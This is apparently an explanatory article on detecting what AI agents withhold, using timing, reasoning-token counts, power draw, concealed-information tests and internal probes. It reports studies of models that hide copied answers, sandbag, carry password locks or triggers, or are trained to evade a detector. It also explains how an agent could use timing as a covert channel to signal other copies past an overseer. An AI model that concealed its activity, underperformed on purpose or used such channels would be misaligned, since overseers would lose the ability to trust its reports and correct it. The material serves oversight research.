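# Inferring what an AI agent withholds from its timing, resource use and actions

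## What an agent can withhold and what traces it leaves

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works with little supervision on tasks such as answering questions, writing and running code, looking things up and operating other software. The people responsible for an agent rely a good deal on its own account of what it knows and has done, but that account can be incomplete or false. An overseer (any person, organization or program that checks what an agent does) may then turn to indirect traces. These are observable by-products of the agent's work, such as the time it took, the amount of reasoning it used, the actions it chose or the power its hardware drew.

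*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The researchers trained a model on mathematics questions that each had the correct answer placed in front, where it looked like a textbook problem number, and rewarded the model for every correct final answer. The model learned to copy the number. One question asks how many of the triangles that join three corners of a cube are irregular, and the correct answer is 24. The model's written solution works through the geometry, reaches a wrong intermediate result, seems to correct itself and ends on 24, without ever mentioning that it copied the number.

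The researchers knew about the copying because they had planted the number and could change it. With a wrong number in front of the question, the model failed. An overseer in ordinary use rarely knows which words of a long prompt to change, and sees only a correct answer with a plausible explanation. (Wang and colleagues built such cases to test TRACE, a detector that measures how early in its reasoning a model could already have given the answer.)

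### Three things to withhold and three ways to do it

The model in the cube example withheld an activity when it left its copying out of its account. An agent can also withhold knowledge, for example by deliberately failing a test on hazardous chemistry when it can answer the questions, which researchers call sandbagging. Or it can withhold a goal. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment close to withholding a goal. The experimenters inserted a thought into a model's private reasoning that told it to leave an expected name, such as Einstein's, out of its answer. Some thoughts gave hatred of humans as the reason, and others gave a mild worry that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted the name. The thoughts changed what the models wrote, but the models did not acknowledge them.

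This division matches the work overseers do. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes three oversight tasks: auditing a model for worrying propensities before release, monitoring it during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. An auditor mostly wants to know about goals and abilities, a monitor about current activity, and an investigator about past activity.

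The evidence available to an overseer depends on how the agent withholds something. A refusal to answer makes the gap visible. An agent that omits something may write only true sentences, in which case checking them one by one will not reveal the omission. A lie leaves a false statement on record, which a log file or a second answer may contradict. The boundaries between these are not sharp. No sentence in the cube solution denies the copying, yet the derivation as a whole presents 24 as the result of geometry, and one could reasonably call that a lie.

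### Why written reasoning can leave out what drove an answer

Language models read and write text in tokens. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a token as the smallest unit a model processes, which can be a character, a piece of a word or a whole word. A model produces one token at a time and computes each from all the tokens before it. Before they answer, many current models write out a stretch of reasoning called the chain of thought, whose tokens are called reasoning tokens. Writing out the reasoning helps because the model can use it as scratch paper when computing later tokens.

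Nothing in this arrangement forces the text to be complete. The model picks each token through an internal calculation, and something can influence that calculation without appearing in the text. The 24 in front of the cube question is an input to every later token, whether or not any of them refers to it. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint works as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, mostly without being mentioned. In that case, no single sentence would look wrong. Training can widen the gap between what influences the model and what it writes. Wang and colleagues rewarded the final answer, so their model got no extra reward for an honest explanation.

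Researchers test whether a model's reasoning leaves out what influenced its answer by planting hints and checking whether the reasoning mentions them. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models with publicly available weights 498 multiple-choice questions, each once in plain form and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. When a hint changed the answer, the share of cases in which the model acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the hidden reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the visible final answers. These figures depend on the scoring method, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

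Hint experiments often use hints that point to a wrong answer, so a model that follows one makes a visible mistake. For instance, one hint in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) is a block of question metadata that lists an incorrect option as the answer, with a success rate of 89%. The cube example is harder because the copied answer is correct, and models may be less likely to acknowledge a hint in that situation. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

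Whether a model discloses a hint's influence also depends on how the hint arrives, and agents get much of their information from tools rather than people. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compares preferences stated by the user with preferences returned by a tool. All 15 models tested followed a preference without saying so more often when it came from a tool. The experimenters wrote the tool calls, so the models did not choose what to look up.

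Written reasoning has some value as evidence, and a gap in it does not always mean concealment. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studied grade-school mathematics with no monitor and no pressure on the model to hide anything, and still found many correct answers with invalid reasoning, more of them on harder problems. It also cites work by Emmons and colleagues, who found that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks they cannot do without writing the steps down. Copying a number takes no such steps, so the overseer needs other evidence for activities of that sort.

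### Side channels

Computer security researchers have long studied such evidence. A side channel is a by-product of a computation that unintentionally reveals information about it. The standard example is the timing attack on encryption, which the cryptographer Paul Kocher announced in *Timing cryptanalysis of RSA, DH, DSS* (December 1995), along with a preliminary draft. The finished paper, *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), starts from a calculation that many encryption systems perform, in which the machine raises a known number *y* to a secret power *x* and keeps the remainder after division by another known number. The machine goes through the binary digits of *x* one at a time, squaring a running product at each step. If the digit is 1, it first multiplies the product by *y*, so a key with more ones takes longer.

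The total running time shows roughly how many ones the key contains. To find the digits themselves, the attacker uses the fact that some multiplications take slightly longer than others. Suppose the attacker already knows the first few digits and has recorded the running times for many messages. For each message, the attacker can work out which multiplication the machine would do next if the next digit were 1, and how long it would take. If the messages with a slow predicted multiplication also tend to have slow total times, the digit is probably 1. If not, it is probably 0. The attacker then uses the same recordings to find the next digit.

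The timing differences are tiny. On Kocher's 120-megahertz computer, one multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds, with a standard deviation of 12, and a complete operation took about 420,000 microseconds. Even so, 250 timings were enough to tell a correct guess from an incorrect one in 88.5% of trials. An attacker who gets a digit wrong can also go back and correct it, because the later predictions stop matching the measurements.

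Repeating the measurement makes this possible. Each measurement contains noise from the clock, from the other digits and from whatever else the machine is doing. This noise raises some measured times and lowers others, so it tends to cancel in an average, while the secret's effect is always in the same direction and remains. The noise in an average of *n* independent measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many measurements. A defender who adds random delays therefore increases the number of measurements an attacker needs but does not stop the attack. In Kocher's example, if 1,000 measurements suffice when the times vary by 10 milliseconds, a delay that varies by a full second raises the requirement by a factor of (1,000/10)², to about 10 million.

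An overseer trying to infer what an AI agent withholds is in a similar position to the attacker in Kocher's timing attack. That attack works only if the machine reuses the same secret across operations and the attacker knows how long each step should take. An overseer can often meet the first condition by asking the same model the same question many times. The second is harder to meet because nobody can calculate in advance how long a language model should reason about a question. The overseer has to measure this in cases where the agent withholds nothing. These measurements form the baseline, and much of the difficulty in reading indirect traces lies in getting a good one.

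### Covert channels

An agent might also use its timing to send a message. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes this possibility for ordinary programs. A customer runs a service program that belongs to someone else and wants to be sure that it does not pass the customer's data to its owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough. The owner receives a copy of the bill, and the program can encode a few bits, perhaps tens of bits, in the amount. The program can also vary how often it moves data between memory and disk, which slows the whole machine in a pattern that another program can detect.

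Lampson classes the bill as a legitimate channel put to improper use and keeps the term "covert channel" for paths "not intended for information transfer at all," such as the program's effect on the load of the system. Noise offers little protection here either, because if the program has any effect on the machine's performance, sender and receiver can agree on a code that gets the message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

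The same quantity can be a side channel, which leaks a secret against its holder's wishes, or a covert channel, which the holder uses on purpose. If an agent takes longer over a question because it is constructing a false story, its delay is a side channel for the overseer. If it lengthens its delays to signal to another copy of itself, the delay is a covert channel meant to bypass the overseer. The two parties to a covert channel cooperate to overcome noise, using a code that the overseer does not know. An overseer reading a side channel gets no such cooperation, and an agent that learns which by-product gives it away has a reason to change it. Most methods for inferring what an agent withholds rely on side channels.

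### How much a trace reveals

Mutual information puts a number on how much one learns about a secret by observing a trace. Suppose an agent has read exactly one of four files, A, B, C or D, and will not say which. If all four are equally likely, the overseer's uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the file. Now suppose the agent was busy for longer than anyone could need for A or B, which are short. Two possibilities remain, and with them log₂ 2 = 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information between secret and trace is the difference:

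I(secret; trace) = H(secret) − H(secret | trace) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit,

where H stands for uncertainty in bits, and the vertical bar means "once the trace is known."

Noise lowers the figure quickly. If the time indicates the right pair of files only three times out of four, a single observation yields about 0.19 bits. Repeated independent observations raise the total toward 1 bit but never above it. If C and D take equally long to read, even repeated timings can't distinguish them.

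In a real example from Kocher, the running time of some software for DES, an older encryption standard with 56-bit keys, can reveal how many of the key's bits are ones. This gives an attacker about 3.95 bits of information about the key on average, which helps only modestly in breaking the code because some 52 bits of uncertainty remain. But an overseer often needs much less information. Whether the agent copied its answer, for example, is a yes-or-no question that one bit of the right kind would settle.

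### Who can see which trace

Different overseers can measure different things. A user sends requests and reads the replies. The developer trains the model and often runs it. A cloud provider owns the machines and may run models for several developers. An outside inspector, such as an auditor or treaty official, depends on what the others agree to show.

| Trace | User | Developer | Cloud provider | Inspector |
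|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Yes, mixed with network and queueing delays | Yes | Yes, as time the chips are busy | From logs or test queries |
| Token counts | Yes, usually including reasoning tokens | Yes | If it runs the model | From logs or test queries |
| Effort (how much of the reasoning the answer needed) | Only with access to the full reasoning text | Yes | If it runs the model | With the developer's help |
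| Actions | Those in the user's own systems | Those that pass through its servers | Partly, as traffic and machine use | From logs |
| Wording of answers to unrelated questions | Yes | Yes | If it runs the model | Yes, with permission to query |
| Power draw | No | On its own hardware | Yes | With meters on site or the provider's records |

Token counts are the easiest trace to get. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four report token counts for each request and list reasoning tokens separately. OpenAI hides the reasoning text from customers but reports the exact number of reasoning tokens, which ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands, and charges for them. Anthropic omits the thinking text by default on its Claude 5 and later models and provides a summary on request. Customers of both companies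 can therefore measure how much a model reasoned but cannot read the reasoning itself, so they miss the acknowledgments that Young found in the reasoning but not in the answers.

Data centers have power meters, and the chips report their own power consumption, but according to Ansari none of the four companies tells customers how much energy a single request uses.

People outside this circle can also see some traces. Du and colleagues describe attacks in which a network eavesdropper infers the lengths of a chatbot's tokens from the size of encrypted data packets. In other attacks they describe, one customer learns how another's prompt begins because the service answers faster when it has recently processed the same opening. These attacks put users' secrets at risk, and any system that exposes more timing data for oversight may expose more of those secrets.

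Inspectors have the weakest position, partly because records expire. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and that approved customers can arrange for no retention, so an investigator who arrives two months after an incident may find nothing to measure. Inspectors also have to trust whoever kept the records. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, including token accounting and power monitoring, and judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself and wants to deceive.

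## Telling an agent that hides something from one that does not know it

If a model gives an auditor a wrong answer to a question about hazardous chemistry, it may be hiding the right answer, or it may never have learned the chemistry. The text is the same in both cases. A refusal is equally ambiguous, because the model may be protecting something it knows, or its developer may have trained it to decline the whole subject regardless of what it knows. The difference matters to the auditor because a hidden ability can reappear as soon as someone finds a way to unlock it, while the model would first have to learn a missing one.

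Psychologists have worked on the same problem in people for much longer. Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues (2017) point out in *Lying Takes Time* that people have no response that occurs only when they lie. A tester therefore has to compare a suspicious response with a baseline, and a poor baseline can make an innocent person look guilty. In one American police interrogation in 2012, the examiner compared the stress in a suspect's voice on questions about a shooting with the stress on harmless questions, such as whether he had ever driven over the speed limit. An innocent man would also find the questions about the shooting more threatening, so extra stress on them would not have shown that he was lying. A good baseline is a question or item that a person with nothing to hide would respond to exactly as they would to the suspicious one.

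The tester also needs to know how often the comparison misleads, and can learn this only from cases where the truth is already known. These cases give the test's hit rate, which is the share of subjects hiding something whom it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of subjects with nothing to hide whom it flags.

### The Concealed Information Test

The Concealed Information Test, which dates from 1959, compares a suspect's bodily responses to a real detail of a crime with their responses to decoys. In *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* (Elaad and Zvi, 2019), students played the murderer in an invented restaurant shooting and tried to hide six details of it, including the hat the killer left behind. In a test of this kind, the examiner names several hats, including the real one, while instruments record the suspect's responses.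 Someone who knows the crime tends to respond more strongly to the real hat, while someone who doesn't know it has no reason to respond to one hat more than another. Nervousness matters less than in an ordinary lie detector test because it affects the responses to all the hats.

An innocent suspect can respond most strongly to the real hat by chance. With five equally plausible hats, this happens one time in five. If the examiner asks about three unrelated details with five options each, the chance that an innocent suspect responds most strongly to the true option every time is (1/5)³, or one in 125. The calculation fails if the true detail stands out among the decoys, or if the suspect has heard about it from the police or the news.

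The test detects recognition, not lying, so a bystander who saw the shooting would recognize the hat too. Murphy and Rissman (2020), in *Evidence of memory from brain data*, add two limits that carry over to AI. The examiner has to know something about the true detail to build the test, so the test cannot uncover a secret that nobody suspects. And a negative result does not show that a memory is absent, since the killer may never have paid attention to the hat or may have forgotten it.

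Within these limits the test works fairly well. In 2003, Ben-Shakhar and Elaad combined the results of many such tests and found an average hit rate of 0.83 and false alarm rate of 0.04, according to *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* (Seymour, Baker and Gaunt, 2013). A later meta-analysis of laboratory studies, which Elaad and Zvi cite, found standardized effects of 1.55 for skin conductance, 1.11 for breathing and 0.89 for heart rate. A standardized effect is the average difference divided by the typical spread of the data, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

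### Reaction times

Reaction time is easier to measure than any of these, and it is the human counterpart of the length of a model's reasoning. In the reaction-time version of the test, people press one button for items they recognize and another for items they do not, and they deny knowing the true detail. Examiners add target items that everyone has to acknowledge, so that someone with a secret cannot press "no" every time without reading.

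Seymour and colleagues had students study photographs of six faces and then deny knowing them. The students took 1,086 milliseconds on average to deny a face they knew and 740 milliseconds to reject one they had never seen. They pressed the correct button 69% of the time for the faces they were hiding and 98% of the time for unfamiliar faces. But they also took 908 milliseconds to truthfully acknowledge the target faces, so a slow answer was not necessarily false.

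Across 114 computer-based studies with 3,307 participants, Suchotzki and colleagues found that lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truths on average. The difference was 49 milliseconds in the Concealed Information Test. The standardized effect over all the studies was about 1.05 after a correction for unpublished results, though it varied widely between studies. The measuring conditions seem to matter a great deal, since two earlier meta-analyses of lying in interviews found effects of only 0.02 and 0.13, neither statistically significant. Interviewers often used stopwatches and recorded only a few answers from people who were under no pressure to reply quickly. The computer-based studies presented at least 20 items of each kind, so much of the noise could average out, as it does in Kocher's timing attack.

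Psychologists have two main explanations for the slowing. One is response conflict, in which the person's first impulse is to press "familiar" and holding it back takes time. The other is orienting, an automatic shift of attention toward anything personally important. klein Selle, Or and colleagues (2023) separated the two in a preregistered experiment, reported in *The role of response conflict in concealed information detection with reaction times*. The 292 participants tried to conceal personal details, either two names or two cities. One group had to press "unfamiliar" when such a detail appeared, while the other only sorted the items into names and cities, which required no false answer. The concealed details slowed the first group by 36 milliseconds and the second by 23, so conflict explains part of the effect and something else, perhaps orienting, explains the rest.

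The slowing varied widely between people. In the group with conflict, it averaged 36 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 34. If it follows a bell curve, about 15% of the people concealing something would show no slowing. klein Selle and colleagues summarized the test's accuracy with the detector AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.84 with conflict and 0.74 without. The experiment had no uninformed participants, so the researchers simulated them to calculate both figures, assuming that uninformed people on average respond equally fast to all items.

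Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the task. In *No evidence for the utility of negative cues* (Kawashima and Kabata, 2026), the concealed item was an object that participants had to ignore during a visual search, and it did not reliably slow them. People may also lie more easily when they choose to. In the color-naming experiments in *Telling Lies* (Williams, Bott and colleagues, 2013), the time difference between lies and truths was smaller when participants chose whether to lie than when the experimenters told them to. Most laboratory studies and many experiments on language models use instructed lies, so their results may overstate how easy it is to detect a freely chosen lie.

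### Countermeasures

People who understand the test can interfere with it. Suchotzki and colleagues analyzed 17 further studies in which participants learned how a test worked or how to beat it. The standardized effect on reaction time fell to 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. But only five of these studies used the Concealed Information Test, and nine used a different test that gives weaker results even when participants lack this knowledge.

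According to the research that Elaad and Zvi review, countermeasures weakened measures of skin conductance in several experiments but often did not affect those of breathing. Measures of eye movement and blinking suffered more than either. Guilty participants who used countermeasures still responded more strongly to the true details than uninformed participants did.

A countermeasure that weakens one sign of concealment can leave another intact. In *The effect of mental countermeasures*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022) had participants steal a ring in a staged crime, then recorded their brain activity while they denied recognizing it. Some had practiced a mental technique that makes decoys more meaningful. The technique made the brain's responses to the ring and the decoys more alike, and the AUC of the recognition response fell from 0.82 to 0.69. After each answer, the test also told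 participants whether they had passed as truthful, though this feedback was random for the ring and the decoys. The brain's response to the feedback still distinguished guilty from innocent participants, with an AUC of 0.80 without the technique and 0.86 with it. The researchers suggest that people with something to hide care about getting away with it on that particular item, and that the technique did not change this.

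When the guilty participants used the technique, all the brain measures combined gave an AUC of 0.79, which is worse than the response to feedback alone. An examiner who did not know which measure the participants had compromised would have had no reason to leave it out. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only 29 usable participants and the experiment tested a single technique.

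### What a flag means when few have anything to hide

A hit rate of 0.83 and a false alarm rate of 0.04 sound like a reliable test. How far to trust a flag also depends on the base rate, the share of subjects who are hiding something in the first place. If *p* is the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(hiding | flagged) = 0.83*p* / (0.83*p* + 0.04(1 − *p*)).

The table shows what happens to 10,000 subjects at two base rates.

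| | Half are hiding something | One in a hundred is |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding something and flagged | 4,150 | 83 |
| Nothing to hide but flagged | 200 | 396 |
| Chance that a flagged subject is hiding something | 95% | 17% |
| Chance that an unflagged subject is hiding something | 15% | 0.2% |

The test is equally good in both columns, but in the right-hand column the innocent outnumber the guilty so heavily that most flags are false, even though only a small percentage of the innocent are flagged. An investigator with one strong suspect may face odds close to those in the left-hand column. A monitor that checks every answer of a mostly honest agent probably sees a smaller share of guilty cases than either column shows.

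A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. If it has the same hit and false alarm rates, a second flag raises the 17% to about 81%. But a subject who triggers a false alarm for a lasting reason, such as a personal association with one of the items, will probably trigger it again. For AI agents, the base rate is also unknown.

### Reading recognition inside a language model

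*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, September 2026) adapted the Concealed Information Test to language models under the name Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR). PIR is a white-box method, meaning it reads the model's internal states, not just its inputs and outputs. It does not use indirect traces like timing or power draw, so its success does not show that anyone could detect the same recognition from outside. It does show that a model's hidden knowledge can be present and readable while the model gives a wrong answer.

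While a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. PIR presents a multiple-choice question and takes the list at the last token of each answer option. It first does this for questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, it subtracts the average list for the wrong options from the list for the correct one, and then averages these differences over all the questions:

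*w* = average of (*x*_correct − average *x*_wrong).

The result, *w*, describes how an option that the model takes to be correct typically differs from the others. For a new question, PIR multiplies each option's list by *w*, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It takes the option with the highest total to be the one the model recognizes. The wrong options serve as the decoys, so PIR needs neither a second model known to be honest nor a set of statements labeled true and false. On the main test model, Gemma 2 9B, ten known questions were enough to find a usable *w*.

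Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. PIR identified the concealed answer with a balanced accuracy, which weights each answer position equally, of 0.70 to 0.87 depending on the model. On questions the models could not answer, it picked the correct option with an accuracy of 0.28 to 0.40, compared with 0.25 for random guessing among four options. These questions serve as a baseline, because a method that simply favored options that look correct to any reader would have scored well on them too.

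A detector can also score well without finding any hidden knowledge, and this error is harder to spot. If a question has two options and the model lies, the truth is the option it did not choose, so the detector only has to read the model's output and reverse it. One such detector scored 0.985 but dropped to chance under a proper control. Dingeto avoided the problem by using more than two options and by fitting *w* on honest answers before testing it on concealed ones.

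PIR also worked on models trained to conceal what they know. Dingeto trained a model to answer correctly only when a trigger was present, and PIR recovered its hidden answers with an accuracy of 0.85. Accuracy was 0.93 on a password-locked model, which other researchers had built to show its ability only after a password. Dingeto also tested unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. After one such method was applied, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions the model had never been able to answer. So PIR can help to tell whether a model is withholding an answer or does not know it, which an audit for sandbagging needs to establish. It does not show whether missing knowledge was removed or was never there. On one outside model that had undergone a different unlearning method, accuracy fell only to 0.51, which suggests that some of the knowledge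 remained.

In practice, an auditor does not know the correct answer, so Dingeto built a detector that compares the score of the option PIR picks with the score of the option the model gave. A large gap suggests concealment. The table compares this detector with black-box cues, mainly the model's confidence in its answer, using AUCs for distinguishing answers the model hides from answers it does not know.

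| Model | Internal states | Black-box cues | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer correctly only with a trigger | 0.72 | 0.65 | – |
| Password-locked | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Circuit-broken (trained to disrupt its own processing of certain content) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Looking inside the model helps only modestly here, because the password-locked and circuit-broken models gave their wrong answers with low confidence, which is visible from outside. It helps more when a model lies confidently. In a separate experiment on Gemma 2 9B, the AUC of the black-box cues for telling concealed from honest answers fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the model's confidence in its wrong answers rose, while the internal detector's AUC stayed near 0.95.

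Few overseers could use this detector, because it needs the model's internal states and a version of the model from before the suspected change, which a developer has but a customer usually does not. It also needs a list of candidate answers, although Dingeto had some success generating the list from the model's own responses to trivia questions. The method fails against a model that has learned to evade it. Dingeto trained one that kept most of its ability but brought PIR down to 0.34, compared with 0.31 for unknown questions. Dingeto retracted an earlier report that a fixed version of the readout survived this attack, because that result rested on a testing error.

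### Where the known answers come from

Dingeto could score PIR only because it was clear in advance what each model knew. Researchers often arrange this with model organisms, models they train or prompt to have a known flaw or secret. In October 2025, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues released three families of them with *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Models in the first family give hints about a secret word, such as "gold," but never write it. Those in the second follow an encoded instruction in their prompt and will not reveal what it means. Those in the third know whether their user is male or female and deny knowing.

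A model that denies having a secret might not have one, so the researchers first checked that the training had worked. They gave each model a task that requires the secret. The model with the secret word had to give hints for a word of its choice, and it passed if it kept choosing the secret one. The model with encoded instructions had to follow new ones that it had not seen in training. The model that knew its user's gender had to answer two-option questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender, which the questions did not reveal. The models scored at or near chance before this training. Afterward, they did about as well as an original model that had been told the secret.

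Cywiński and colleagues then had a small language model act as auditor and guess the secret with the help of various methods. When the auditor's questions asked for the secret directly, the best methods led to the right guess more than 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. These were black-box methods, which changed only the text given to the secret-keeping model. Almost none of the methods worked well for the secret word. The auditor always knew what kind of secret to look for, which a real auditor might not.

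White-box methods helped too, though less. To check that the improvement came from the secret, the researchers ran the same methods on the original models. They found no improvement, except for a small one with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The white-box methods did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, a problem that also affects indirect traces. If the refusal is just a habit, the model may not process the hidden word at all, leaving an overseer nothing to measure at that moment. Tasks that the model can do well only by using what it hides are therefore more informative than direct questions.

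Artificial secrets can also be too easy to find. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations. This narrow training left such strong traces inside the models that white-box methods looked unrealistically good. The final version used ten times as many unrelated examples as examples about the secret.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, looked for secrets that no researcher had planted. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models often refuse to answer questions on these subjects or give false information. The researchers' test has 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that belong in the answers.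 For a question about how people in China remember the Tiananmen protests, these facts include candles and the photograph known as Tank Man. The researchers collected 20 responses per question from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, kept the facts that came up at least three times, and had another model check them.

This procedure establishes that the facts are true, but not that a censored model knows them, for which the evidence is indirect. The two models in the main experiments, both from the Qwen3 family, sometimes correctly answered questions they usually answered falsely. They also revealed more facts after the researchers applied methods that contained no information about the censored subjects. The smaller model mentioned 26% of the facts over ten ordinary responses per question, and 73% after training on examples of honesty about unrelated matters. That training could not have taught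 the model these facts, so it must already have known most of them, apart from a few that are easy to guess, such as the candles. As with the wrong chemistry answer, the model may still be hiding the remaining 27%, or it may never have learned them.

No method eliminated false answers. Two black-box methods also worked on three much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1, so the results are not limited to small models. Some of the improvement had little to do with honesty, since filling the conversation with ordinary, unrelated exchanges alone made the answers more truthful. This may be because the censorship training does not carry over well to long conversations.

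Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the censored models could detect their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, the censored models judged it almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. The test left out answers that were partly true and partly false, which would have been harder to judge. Asking a model about its own last answer was less reliable. The smaller model reported inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

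## Reading response time and length of reasoning

A language model's counterpart to human reaction time is the number of tokens it writes before it answers. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) explain in *Time Will Tell* that each token takes roughly the same time to write, so the total time grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Reading the prompt adds little time because the model processes the prompt's words in parallel. An overseer who cannot see the reasoning can therefore gauge its length from the token count, if the provider reports it, or from the response time.

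### Reasoning tokens under instructions to lie

*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lying makes models reason longer, much as it slows people down. The researchers gave three models 210 four-option multiple-choice questions. Analytic questions required the model to apply a stated rule to a case, descriptive questions covered facts or common opinion, and normative questions were about what someone should do.

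The models answered every question in three roles: a truth-teller, a liar ("someone who always says what is actually false") and a speaker who does not care whether a statement is true. The researchers call the third role a bullshitter, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. They expected it to need the fewest tokens, since such a speaker has no reason to work out the truth or to suppress it. The instructions told the models to think step by step and then give a single letter. The models had no memory of earlier questions, and the final data contain 11 to 20 passes through the whole set for each model.

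The models gave the correct answer at least 99.9% of the time when told to be truthful and a wrong one 96% to 98% of the time when told to lie. The researchers left answers that didn't follow the instruction out of the comparison.

| | Gemma-4-e4b | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen-3.5-9b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the final data | 12,600 | 11,970 | 6,930 |
| Reasoning tokens, truthful compared with lying | 10.3% fewer | 50.9% fewer | 68.0% fewer |
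| Reasoning tokens, truthful compared with indifferent | 9.4% fewer | 51.8% fewer | 75.3% fewer |
| Correct answers in the indifferent role | 11.9% | 76.1% | 41.2% |

Truthful answers took the fewest tokens in all three models, but the size of the difference varied a great deal. A lie took about 1.1 times as many tokens as a truthful answer in Gemma, twice as many in GPT-OSS and three times as many in Qwen. (These figures compare geometric means, which a few very long texts distort less than they would an ordinary average.)

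In Gemma, lies took 22.7% more tokens than truthful answers on analytic questions and 11.3% more on normative ones, but the difference on descriptive questions was under 2% and not statistically significant. Morales and colleagues suggest that descriptive questions need so few steps that lying adds little. In GPT-OSS, lies were longer than truthful answers for every type of question, and they took 1.9 to 2.3 times as many tokens whether the topic was honesty, harm, fairness, rights or nothing moral. For Qwen, the statistical models meant to compare question types did not fit reliably.

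Gemma also skipped its reasoning in 14.2% of answers, which the table's token comparison leaves out. The rate was 28.4% as a truth-teller, 5.8% as a liar and 8.2% in the indifferent role. The other two models always reasoned. If an overseer saw equal numbers of truthful answers and lies from Gemma, an answer without reasoning would be truthful about 83% of the time, but an answer with reasoning would be a lie only about 57% of the time.

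### What the extra tokens may reflect

One explanation is the response conflict that psychologists describe in people, along with the work of choosing a lie. Some of the reasoning texts fit this explanation well. In one, GPT-OSS identified D as the correct answer, ruled it out because a liar must answer falsely, and picked A from the other three options. Gemma sometimes ranked the wrong options by how strong a lie each would be, and Qwen considered which would sound most convincing.

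Other texts point to the effort of playing an unusual role. Qwen's reasoning included doubts about whether the instruction to lie applied to its choice of option, and Gemma's included checks of its final letter against its role. A third possibility is conflict with the models' training, which rewards honest and helpful answers. Qwen's reasoning sometimes included the suspicion that the role was a test of whether it would break its safety rules. Morales and colleagues did not count how often any of this happened, so we can't tell from the examples how much each explanation contributes.

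The indifferent role was meant to help separate these explanations, but the results went against the researchers' expectations. Every model used more tokens in this role than when telling the truth, and Qwen used more than when lying. GPT-OSS is the most informative case because it answered correctly 76.1% of the time in this role and still used about twice as many tokens as when telling the truth. Much of the increase may therefore come from the strange instruction rather than from saying something false. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the models were told both to disregard the truth and to think carefully, and some spent tokens on that contradiction. The experiment also had no equally odd but truthful role, which would have shown how many tokens an odd role adds by itself.

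An agent that lies for its own reasons doesn't have to work out how to play an assigned role, but there is less evidence on such lies. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, studied models that deceive without being instructed to. According to Morales and colleagues, a later analysis from this line of work found longer reasoning when four models, including GPT-OSS, misrepresented their own actions. This is consistent with the idea that lying itself requires extra tokens. But the lies were not randomly assigned, and the situations that lead a model to lie may also require more reasoning whether or not it lies.

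The results are not all consistent. Morales and colleagues also cite a 2024 hackathon report in which GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model that does not reason before answering, produced fewer tokens when it deceived. A model that copies a planted answer may also write about as much as one that works the answer out, so measuring raw length can miss copying entirely.

### Why a group difference does not detect a single lie

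Morales and colleagues compared thousands of answers to the same questions, but did not test whether a token count can identify a single lie. An overseer usually has only one answer to one question, and no truthful version to compare it with.

Token counts vary widely for reasons unrelated to withholding. For *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1. On mathematics problems, about a fifth of the texts had fewer than 2,000 tokens and about a fifth had more than 10,000. On medical questions, about a fifth had fewer than 500 and about a fifth had more than 1,200.

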